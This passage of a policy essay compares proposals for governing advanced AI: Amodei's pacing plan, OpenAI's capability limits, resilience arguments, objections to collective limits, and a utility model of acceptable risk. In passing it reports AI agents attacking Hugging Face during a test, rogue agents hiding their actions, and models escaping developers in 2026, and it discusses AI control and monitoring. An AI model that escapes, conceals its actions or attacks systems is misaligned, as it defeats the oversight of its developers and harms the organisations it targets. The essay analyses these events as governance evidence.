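Eight days later, on the same day as Amodei's second essay on pacing, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a broader proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president. They call for limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people. Developers could loosen these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

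In one respect this goes further than Amodei's plan. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. On that view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify unlimited progress, and people would have to decide how large a gap in ability to accept. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

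The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen if a company did not. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that it has no timetable and no role for government. OpenAI's leaders have been more specific elsewhere. In September Pachocki called for compulsory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards.

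In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version. A limit that ends when safety problems are fixed is still a limit, provided that someone other than the developers it restricts decides when the fixes are good enough. The criticism is fair to the later post, which doesn't give that decision to anyone independent.

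The two companies' plans compare as follows.

| | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | How soon a new model can help build the next, and progress that outruns safety | How far superintelligence surpasses people |
| How to measure capability | Capability tests, not yet specified | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| What a company must show | Risk assessments, outside tests and adequate safeguards | Sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor the model |
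| Who would check | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| Who would enforce it | The government, which could block training, internal use or release | Not stated |
| What the company has done | Admitted evaluators, adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Paused training and testing in September and published its perplexity scores |

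Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a concrete measure, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI has proposed a measure but no one to enforce it. A law could combine OpenAI's idea of agreed conditions for each step with the inspections and penalties that Amodei wants.

### Whether the companies can be trusted to ask for limits

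Dave Karpf objects that the head of the leading company should not set the pace. When Anthropic judges that a model is safe enough, it is also deciding when it can start earning money from that model. It chose the length of its own waiting period and can shorten it at any time. Amodei answers that he wants the government to make these decisions and to bind Anthropic along with everyone else, so he and Karpf are closer than they first appear. But officials will depend heavily on the companies for technical advice, and Amodei has written the first outline of the law. Embedded evaluators would help if they reported to the government as well as to the company.

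A harsher charge is that Anthropic wants limits because it would profit from them. Audits and licences take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a start-up's. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. And if every company had to wait equally long, the leader would keep its lead. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced his plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence of a motive, but it suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company much.

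Amodei's defenders can point to parts of his plan that would not suit a company trying to shut out rivals. An analysis in Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks for lighter rules for smaller companies not working at the frontier. His plan would also leave Anthropic exposed to lawsuits and stricter state laws. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman warned in September against concentrating AI power in a few hands, and backed independent auditors and shared standards.

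Some of the proposed rules would also hurt the leader more than its rivals. A fixed limit on capability stops the leading company first and lets the others catch up. Anthropic's support for such a limit would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than support for an equal waiting period. A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. Lawmakers can guard against self-interest by asking how each rule would affect smaller competitors and whether it would still bind Anthropic when obeying it became expensive.

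David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump chose in 2024 to advise him on AI, replies more simply that the companies are free to slow down now. No law requires Anthropic to train its next model. Supporters of pacing answer that this is a collective action problem, so a company can sensibly ask for a rule that it would not adopt by itself. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and antitrust law may stop the companies from agreeing privately to slow down.

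This is a good answer to the suggestion that the companies must be insincere, but it does not justify all of their current speed. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends writing into law, and the company has not shown that 14 days is the longest it can reasonably wait. If antitrust lawyers allowed it, Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days as soon as its main rivals did the same. It would lose little if they refused, and the offer would show whether competition was what kept it from waiting longer.

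## The case for relying on institutions to adapt

A ban or a speed limit acts on the companies that build AI, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into the hospitals, utilities and government agencies that have to adapt to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They call AI "normal" in this sense, which doesn't mean they think it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

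### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often conflate. Invention produces a new AI method. Innovation turns the method into a product. Diffusion spreads the product through the economy as people adopt it and change how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Large language models were the invention, and AI code editors were the product. Diffusion begins with individuals making simple apps for themselves and may end with software tailored closely to each person.

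Diffusion is usually the slowest stage. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to connect it to patients' records, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. The delay therefore gives institutions many chances to step in. A regulator can refuse approval, or an insurer can demand better safeguards.

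The guide also warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to a reasoning model automatically. Some obstacles to diffusion are habits that take years to change, but a company can remove others immediately by changing a default setting.

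Doctors are another example. In an American Medical Association survey, most said they used AI, but the guide points out that this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures predate the rapid advances of 2026, so doctors may be adopting current models faster. Evidence from the wider economy also fits slow diffusion. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who fears AI's dangers more than they do but agrees with them about jobs. He points to average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

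Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it is weak evidence against catastrophe, because the most dangerous uses of AI may be rare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the same essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A model can also cause harm before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that in their original essay they had paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing.

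Some important industries may also be adopting AI too quickly. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the use of AI in power and water systems to the way utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They want operators to build in safeguards now, before doing so becomes too expensive and while enough staff remain to intervene when something fails.

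### Why intelligence is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Warnings about superintelligence usually assume that a far more intelligent system would also be far more powerful, but power depends heavily on access to money, machinery and data, and on people's cooperation. A system that designs a new medicine still needs a laboratory to make it and patients willing to try it. An AI system could not remove these limits by improving its own design, so they do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

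They also doubt that extra intelligence helps equally with every task. In chess, more calculation produces better moves, so computers now play far better than people. But an election result depends partly on events that no amount of calculation can predict. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

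This argument is a good reply to the claim that a sufficiently clever machine could do anything. It is less reassuring about Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Hacking is more like chess than like forecasting elections, because an agent can try an attack, see at once whether it worked and try again. Success also brings power directly, since an agent that breaks into a bank or an automated laboratory may gain access that it was supposed to lack. Kapoor and Narayanan now treat cyberattacks as an urgent special case because agents can carry them out on their own, and they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in this field.

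### What the optimists now concede

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor joined Rishi Bommasani to launch STABL, a non-profit that will study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They take the prospect of recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure progress towards it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had thought AI researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement, although they conceded in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

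They still deny that capability alone will set the pace of change. The title refers to a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives see the potential but expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and his co-authors think some of the industry's strongest critics share this view and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve existing institutions as they are. The missing quadrant is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously and want to reform institutions as well as rely on them.

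Medicine shows what such reform might involve. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors ask whether regulators could safely shorten the process, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. They differ less from the AI executives here than the chart suggests, since Amodei also wants faster approval of AI-discovered medicines.

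Their main evidence against imminent self-improvement is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that AI cannot yet replace a good researcher. It does not rule out AI greatly speeding up research, because much of the work of improving a model can be checked. Even if an agent cannot choose worthwhile questions, it may still run hundreds of useful experiments for a researcher who chooses them.

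Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their minds most about AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a system so that it cannot do serious harm even if its goals are wrong. In 2025 they wrote that this did not seem particularly hard, but they now say it is not a solved problem. They believe known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that more capable agents will require better ones. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for standards of organisational governance as "a key way to pace the frontier". They have moved some way towards Amodei's position on rules for developers.

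### How resilience works

Developers try to limit what a model can do or make it refuse dangerous requests. Resilience adds protection outside the model to keep its capabilities from leading to harm. The newsletter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes resilience as handling the risks that remain after developers have done their best with safeguards.

Cybersecurity is the most developed example. Defenders try to find flaws before attackers do. Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and programmers use fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. The developer then writes a fix, called a patch, which everyone who runs the software has to install. Because some attacks will succeed anyway, organisations divide their networks so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot reach the rest. They also watch for unusual activity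 and keep backups to restore what they lose.

For years, fuzzers have been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. They expect AI to help defenders in the same way, but warn that attackers could have the advantage for a time.

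Attackers have had such an advantage before. As the internet spread, worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders responded by improving browsers and operating systems and getting better at patching them, rather than by restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful and that government action to improve security might have reduced the harm.

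This history is evidence for the optimists, because people made the internet safer while its use kept growing. But the early attackers were human, and the damage they did left defenders able to recover and improve. A hostile group with an AI system much more capable than those attackers might find a flaw and exploit it at thousands of sites before anyone else knew about it. Software is also unusually easy to repair, because one patch can be copied to millions of computers at almost no cost, which is impossible with a vaccine.

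Defences also have to reach the organisations that need them. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They want experts to use AI to look for flaws in these organisations' systems as well as in those of technology companies, and they want outsiders to be paid for reporting flaws in both.

Kapoor and Narayanan report that cybersecurity practitioners largely attribute the year's escapes, including the attack on Hugging Face, to AI companies' failure to take basic precautions. If the practitioners are right, ordinary defences, when used, can still stop today's agents. That is weak evidence that they would stop a far more capable system that plans its attacks carefully and hides them.

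AI could also make good defences less effective by making attacks easier to launch, even without new kinds of attack. In a hypothetical organisation with three independent defences that each stop 90 per cent of attacks, one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. If AI lets an attacker make a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 63 per cent. Defenders can add another equally good layer, which would cut the chance to about 10 per cent, and they can also block an attacker after the first few failures. They can therefore keep up with more frequent attacks, but only if they keep improving their defences.

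Kapoor and Narayanan would apply the same method to biological weapons. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from an AI system still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

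### Whether society would survive the first failure

The main objection to resilience is that some harms could be irreversible, which also worries supporters of prohibition. If a superintelligence permanently disempowered people, nobody could correct the failure afterward.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply with what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will appear in mild forms before it becomes catastrophic. In their September essay, they cite the year's incidents as support. The public learned of rogue agents, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

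Events in 2026 followed this pattern, which should count in the hypothesis's favour. However, people can record only the incidents they detect. If future systems become good at hiding, a lack of warnings will look the same whether the systems are safe or deceptive. Warnings also have to change what companies do. Two model escapes in 2026 came early enough to be useful warnings, but the first did not prevent the second. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after one model escaped, and another escaped in September.

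The other difficulty is that institutions need time to adapt. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently. They use "shock" to mean the period after a discovery when people do not yet know how to handle its harmful uses. They argue that these uses tend to come first because destroying things is easier than building them. They cite social media and industrially produced junk food as technologies whose harms people have failed to contain. Both have existed for decades, so they are better evidence that institutions can fail even with plenty of time than that AI is moving too fast for them.

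Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of diffusion gives a stronger reason to worry about speed, because defences also have to diffuse. A small hospital needs money, staff and management attention before it can adopt AI-assisted security, while a criminal can use the same model on the day of its release. Slow adoption therefore delays protection against AI misuse as well as AI's effects on employment.

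Kapoor and Narayanan answer that limits on AI would not give society much extra time. The main techniques are widely known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck for AI as strict as enriched uranium is for nuclear weapons. A discovery that made training much cheaper could also make restrictions fail suddenly, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on them instead of preparing.

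That is a persuasive reason to prepare in any case, but a less persuasive reason to reject every limit. A few months could be enough to patch critical systems, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Their estimate also assumes that developers in several countries are free to keep up with the leader. An enforced agreement between the United States and China that covered advanced chips might last longer, if both countries kept it.

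### Who would have to act

Relying on institutions to adapt still takes collective action. Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience requires far more people to act than restricting a few AI companies does. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to share warnings, and schools, hospitals and power companies have to act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, and they think this is one reason politicians are tempted by emergency powers over AI companies, which a president can use without waiting for anyone else.

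Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society become more resilient to AI. That money could pay for security work that a small hospital or town could never afford. But a foundation cannot require a power company to separate its networks. Society would also be relying on a foundation tied to a leading AI developer to pay for protection against AI. Governments would still have to set minimum standards and fund organisations that the foundation did not choose to help.

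This collective action is easier than a ban in one respect, because partial cooperation still helps. If half of a country's hospitals improve their security, those hospitals are safer whatever the other half do, whereas a ban on superintelligence could fail if a single developer broke it. But some defences have the same weakness as a ban. If nine suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and a tenth does not, an attacker can buy from the tenth. Screening would need rules that cover every supplier in every country that exports synthetic DNA.

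## The case against collective limits

Screening rules, speed limits and bans all need someone with the power to enforce them, and many people think enforcing them would do more harm than it prevented. Some expect limits to delay progress that would save lives and create wealth. Others expect them to let a rival country take the lead in AI. Others fear that a body able to stop AI everywhere could become a lasting tyranny.

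Opponents of limits often combine these arguments, although they can conflict. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, ran polls about a technology too dangerous for everyone to have. He asked whether people would rather let one body monopolise it or delay it for ten years. Buterin (2023) reports in *My techno-optimism* that large majorities on three platforms chose delay, whoever the monopolist was. The respondents were not a random sample, but their choice shows that someone who fears concentrated power may welcome a delay that a believer in progress would call deadly.

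### The cost of delay

The best-known statement of the argument from progress is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen. In its opening lines, quoted by 404 Media, he complains that pessimists blame technology for problems such as lost jobs and ill health and describe it as "ever on the verge of ruining everything". He believes that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

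A Fortune columnist (2023) replied by asking who wanted to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. Even the MIRI draft treaty would permit drug discovery. The charge of murder would also apply to a regulator that spends years testing a medicine while some patients die. Few people call this murder, because testing also keeps dangerous medicines off the market. Whether delay is right depends on how many lives it saves as well as how many are lost because of it.

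History supports Andreessen's claim that technology has done far more good than harm. Buterin points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which even the drops during the world wars are small compared with the overall rise. But governments prevented some of the harms people feared. Under an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without making people give up their refrigerators.

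Other opponents think the danger is exaggerated. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for example, calls the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

A newer version of the argument starts from the premise that the danger is real. A writer who uses the name wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The writer thinks a pause would probably become permanent, because investors are paying for most of AI's current progress. If a pause scared them away, further progress would depend only on the slow improvement of computer chips.

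The argument that frightened investors could stall AI for decades seriously challenges the idea that humanity can wait for safety and still enjoy the benefits later. But investors lost interest in AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back both times. They would have a stronger reason to return to a technology that had already proved its worth. The argument also supports limits in one respect, because if investors could stall AI for that long, governments could slow it considerably without policing the whole world.

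### The lead over a rival

The Trump administration's main argument against limits is that if America slows down and China does not, China will gain the economic and military advantages and set the rules for everyone else. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which David Sacks helped to write, describes the United States as racing for global dominance in AI and treats heavy regulation as an obstacle to winning. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the day the companies signed the White House accord, he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

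This is a good objection to a limit that binds only one country, but it is weaker against a shared limit that both countries keep. Its supporters also accept some limits. They want to restrict their rival while leaving their own companies free, and the Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips.

The first nuclear race suggests some caution about this reasoning. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get one first. They carried on after Germany's defeat, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

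A lead in superintelligence would also be worth little to a country that lost control of the technology. Whether a country should accept more danger to stay ahead depends on how bad it would be for the rival to win. In an invented example, racing brings a 30 per cent chance that somebody loses control, and slowing down cuts this to 10 per cent. When nobody loses control, the country has a 90 per cent chance of leading if it races and a 60 per cent chance if it slows down. Its own lead scores 100, the rival's lead 40 and loss of control zero. The expected score is then about 66 for racing and about 68 for slowing down. If the rival's lead is as bad as loss of control and also scores zero, the expected score is 63 for racing and 54 for slowing down.

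The case for racing depends on a rival's victory being almost as bad as catastrophe. That could be true if the victory were permanent and the rival brutal. But falling behind, unlike extinction, is something countries have often recovered from.

Some people who make the national argument expect to impose limits after winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a cap on its computing power. Buterin (2025) objects in *d/acc* that this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power. He would rather negotiate equal limits for everyone, even though that is hard.

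### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom's paper gives reasons both to want and to fear a powerful global authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the others have been shades of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody can uninvent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

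Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. A government could close the physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but somebody would rediscover the secret and people would hide some of the materials. Among billions of people, a few hundred would probably be willing to destroy a city.

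The urn also shows why a good record is only modest reassurance. Suppose one major invention in a thousand is a black ball. A civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of drawing a thousand balls safely, and its people might then conclude that technology was harmless. But they would have a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next thousand.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

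- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve shared problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

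Easily made weapons are only one way a civilisation could be vulnerable. A technology might instead give powerful states a reason to strike first, as nuclear weapons might have done if a first strike could have destroyed all of an enemy's missiles. It might give millions of people a reason to do things that each cause a little damage, such as burning fuel if the climate were far more sensitive. Or it might carry a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom considers it lucky that they had not made a similar mistake about whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

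### Policing the world

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks stopping all technological development would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe. He expects changing people's motives to achieve little against weapons that are easy to make, since one remaining fanatic might be enough to cause mass destruction. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but doubts that this alone would solve a lasting vulnerability.

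That leaves extremely effective policing within countries and strong government above them. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones stream continuously to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. A global authority would have to compel reluctant countries to take part, because a single pandemic weapon released from one of them could kill billions elsewhere.

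Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also leaves the overall balance of arguments undecided. He warns that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His main worry about waiting is that the system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could build it early and leave it switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

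Readers can therefore use the paper to argue for global control as protection against a black ball, or to show how that argument leads to tyranny. The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times in 2025 that people who worry about existential risks tend to propose world government, and that a totalitarian world state should count among the dangers.

Buterin argues that the central authority is often itself the source of the risk. He says that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The second example is better evidence, because the pandemic's origin is still disputed. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, though he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI disaster. Bostrom himself quotes an earlier warning by the writer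 Julian Sanchez that a surveillance system would be hard to dismantle once established, and dangerous in the wrong hands.

The paper's definition of devastation includes the loss of 15 per cent of humanity. Humanity could recover from that, terrible as it would be, but a permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. A policy that prevented the loss but created a substantial chance of such a tyranny could do more harm than good. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some of the people it watched, and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual it was meant to stop.

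How much of this applies to AI depends on how cheap it becomes to build dangerous AI. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the same category as first strikes, because in both cases a few powerful actors have reasons to take a terrible risk. As long as training needs huge data centres, those actors could prevent the race by agreement, without monitoring everyone else. But Buterin expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do about five years later. A ban that lasted for decades would have to cover home computers or suppress research, as the MIRI draft proposes. The fear of tyranny is therefore a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a slowdown of a few years.

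### Buterin's alternative

Buterin wants protection that does not depend on a central authority. He calls his approach "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that do not give more power to a central authority.

He illustrates the approach with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Researchers identify a new virus, and a software update allows people's pocket air testers to detect it. Hospitals can make a vaccine from freely available instructions. Air filters already slow the spread, and the outbreak ends even though only about 60 per cent of people follow the basic precautions. The story shows the appeal of an approach that needs neither full cooperation nor surveillance, but it is not evidence that such devices would work.

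AI safety researchers objected that this would take too long if superintelligence were only about six years away. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism of his original essay, and in 2025 he set out what he would do if it were right. He would begin with legal liability for people who use AI and the companies that develop or supply it. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security, but it could ruin a small hospital that could not afford better defences.

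If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not home computers, would contain a component that required three digital signatures each week to keep them running. Each signature would come from a different international body, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not stop one country while secretly exempting another. When Sanders proposed halting data centre construction in December 2025, Buterin replied that building this kind of "pause button" would be better than slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*.

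He calls both measures temporary stopgaps, and a rough calculation supports him. If the computing power needed for training fell during a pause at the yearly rate that the MIRI researchers cite, better methods would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. But the cut would also slow the search for better methods, so the pause might last somewhat longer.

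With the pause button, any one of the three bodies could stop AI everywhere by refusing to sign. But that power is much narrower than Bostrom's panopticon, since the bodies could not read anyone's messages or arrest anyone. A harder problem is that chipmakers would have to install the component before the crisis, and a country with its own chip factories could leave it out.

### Limits that need no world government

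Many limits would require much less power than the critics fear, as the following comparison shows.

| Limit | Who would enforce it | What they would control |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | National courts | Payments by companies and users after damage occurs |
| Amodei's waiting period and power to block models | A national government | The frontier developers in that country |
| Buterin's pause button | Three international bodies | Whether industrial AI chips can run |
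| The MIRI draft treaty | A council led by the United States and China | Large groups of chips, training runs and some research |
| Bostrom's panopticon | Every state, under a global authority | Everything people do |

Courts and national regulators already hold similar powers over medicines and aircraft, and most countries where they do are not tyrannies. A US law could affect much of the world's most advanced AI because several leading developers are American. It would not stop a determined rival abroad, so its supporters also want international agreements.

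The draft treaty limits research and allows force against non-members, which makes the fear of concentrated power hard to dismiss. Someone could reasonably support the first two rows of the table and reject the fourth. Accepting a waiting period does not commit anyone to a world government, unless each limit makes the next one much harder to resist. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by giving emergency powers an expiry date and letting courts review their use.

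### How a race without limits could concentrate power

Power could still become concentrated if limits were rejected. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. A government or company whose AI systems could do these jobs would need the consent of far fewer people. A national dictator could also use the AI in Bostrom's panopticon, without any treaty or world government. If AI then sped up its own development, a small lead could grow until nobody could challenge the leader.

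Buterin raised a related objection in a November 2026 dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander. Under what Alexander calls "plan C", the AI companies most concerned with safety would race ahead of the others, pause near the point of danger and use their lead to make their systems safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that this is the same as the nationalist plan, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side race for power before the bad side can get it. He also worries that several companies could adopt the plan at once, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Each would then see the others as dangerous, which would lead to an arms race.

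Alexander's reply narrows the disagreement. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and after that a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He would support racing only if both fail, and he accepts that the companies might not manage to pause. Fear of concentrated power therefore gives both men a reason to want a shared limit.

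A company that won the race might not keep the power. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks how far the leading developers' plans amount to letting their own AI systems take over for good reasons. He thinks most of the companies know that people do not want this but have no better plan. He finds every alternative worse except not building superintelligence.

Buterin proposes spreading AI more widely through open-weight models, combined with distributed defences and international oversight. Wide access would make it harder for one company or country to dominate. It would also make a later pause less effective, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. His pause button could still shut down the industrial chips that run the largest models, but it would not stop a dangerous model small enough to run at home.

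## Where added capability stops being worth its risk

The danger point is where the next step in capability brings more risk than its benefits are worth, whatever the earlier steps achieved. Opponents of limits cite everything technology has done for people, and supporters of a ban cite everything a superintelligence could destroy, but neither total shows what the next step would add. A society that has gained enormously from AI can therefore be right to refuse the next model, or to accept a risky one if the gain is large enough.

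### A single step

Suppose the next step in AI capability would multiply everyone's income by m but carries a one-off chance p of killing everyone. Set today's income at 1, and let utility, economists' term for how good an outcome is for a person, be 0 for death and 6 for being alive at today's income. The 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

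The step is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the higher income is more than 6, the current utility. The highest acceptable risk is therefore the gain in utility divided by the utility after the gain.

The largest risk worth accepting depends on how much extra income benefits people who are already rich. If utility is logarithmic (6 + ln c, where c is income and today's income is 1), every doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.69. If utility is 7 − 1/c, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility never exceeds 7, however high income rises. For a doubling of today's income, the largest acceptable risk is 0.69 ÷ 6.69, or about 10 per cent, under the logarithmic formula and 0.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 8 per cent, under the other.

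| Change in income | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, utility of 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 10% | 8% |
| From 1 to 10 | 28% | 13% |
| From 10 to 20 | 8% | 0.7% |
| From 1 to infinity | Anything short of certain death | 14% |

People ten times richer than today's would gain less from another doubling and have a better life to lose. The tolerable risk of each further step therefore shrinks as people grow richer, slowly under the logarithmic formula and very quickly under the other formula.

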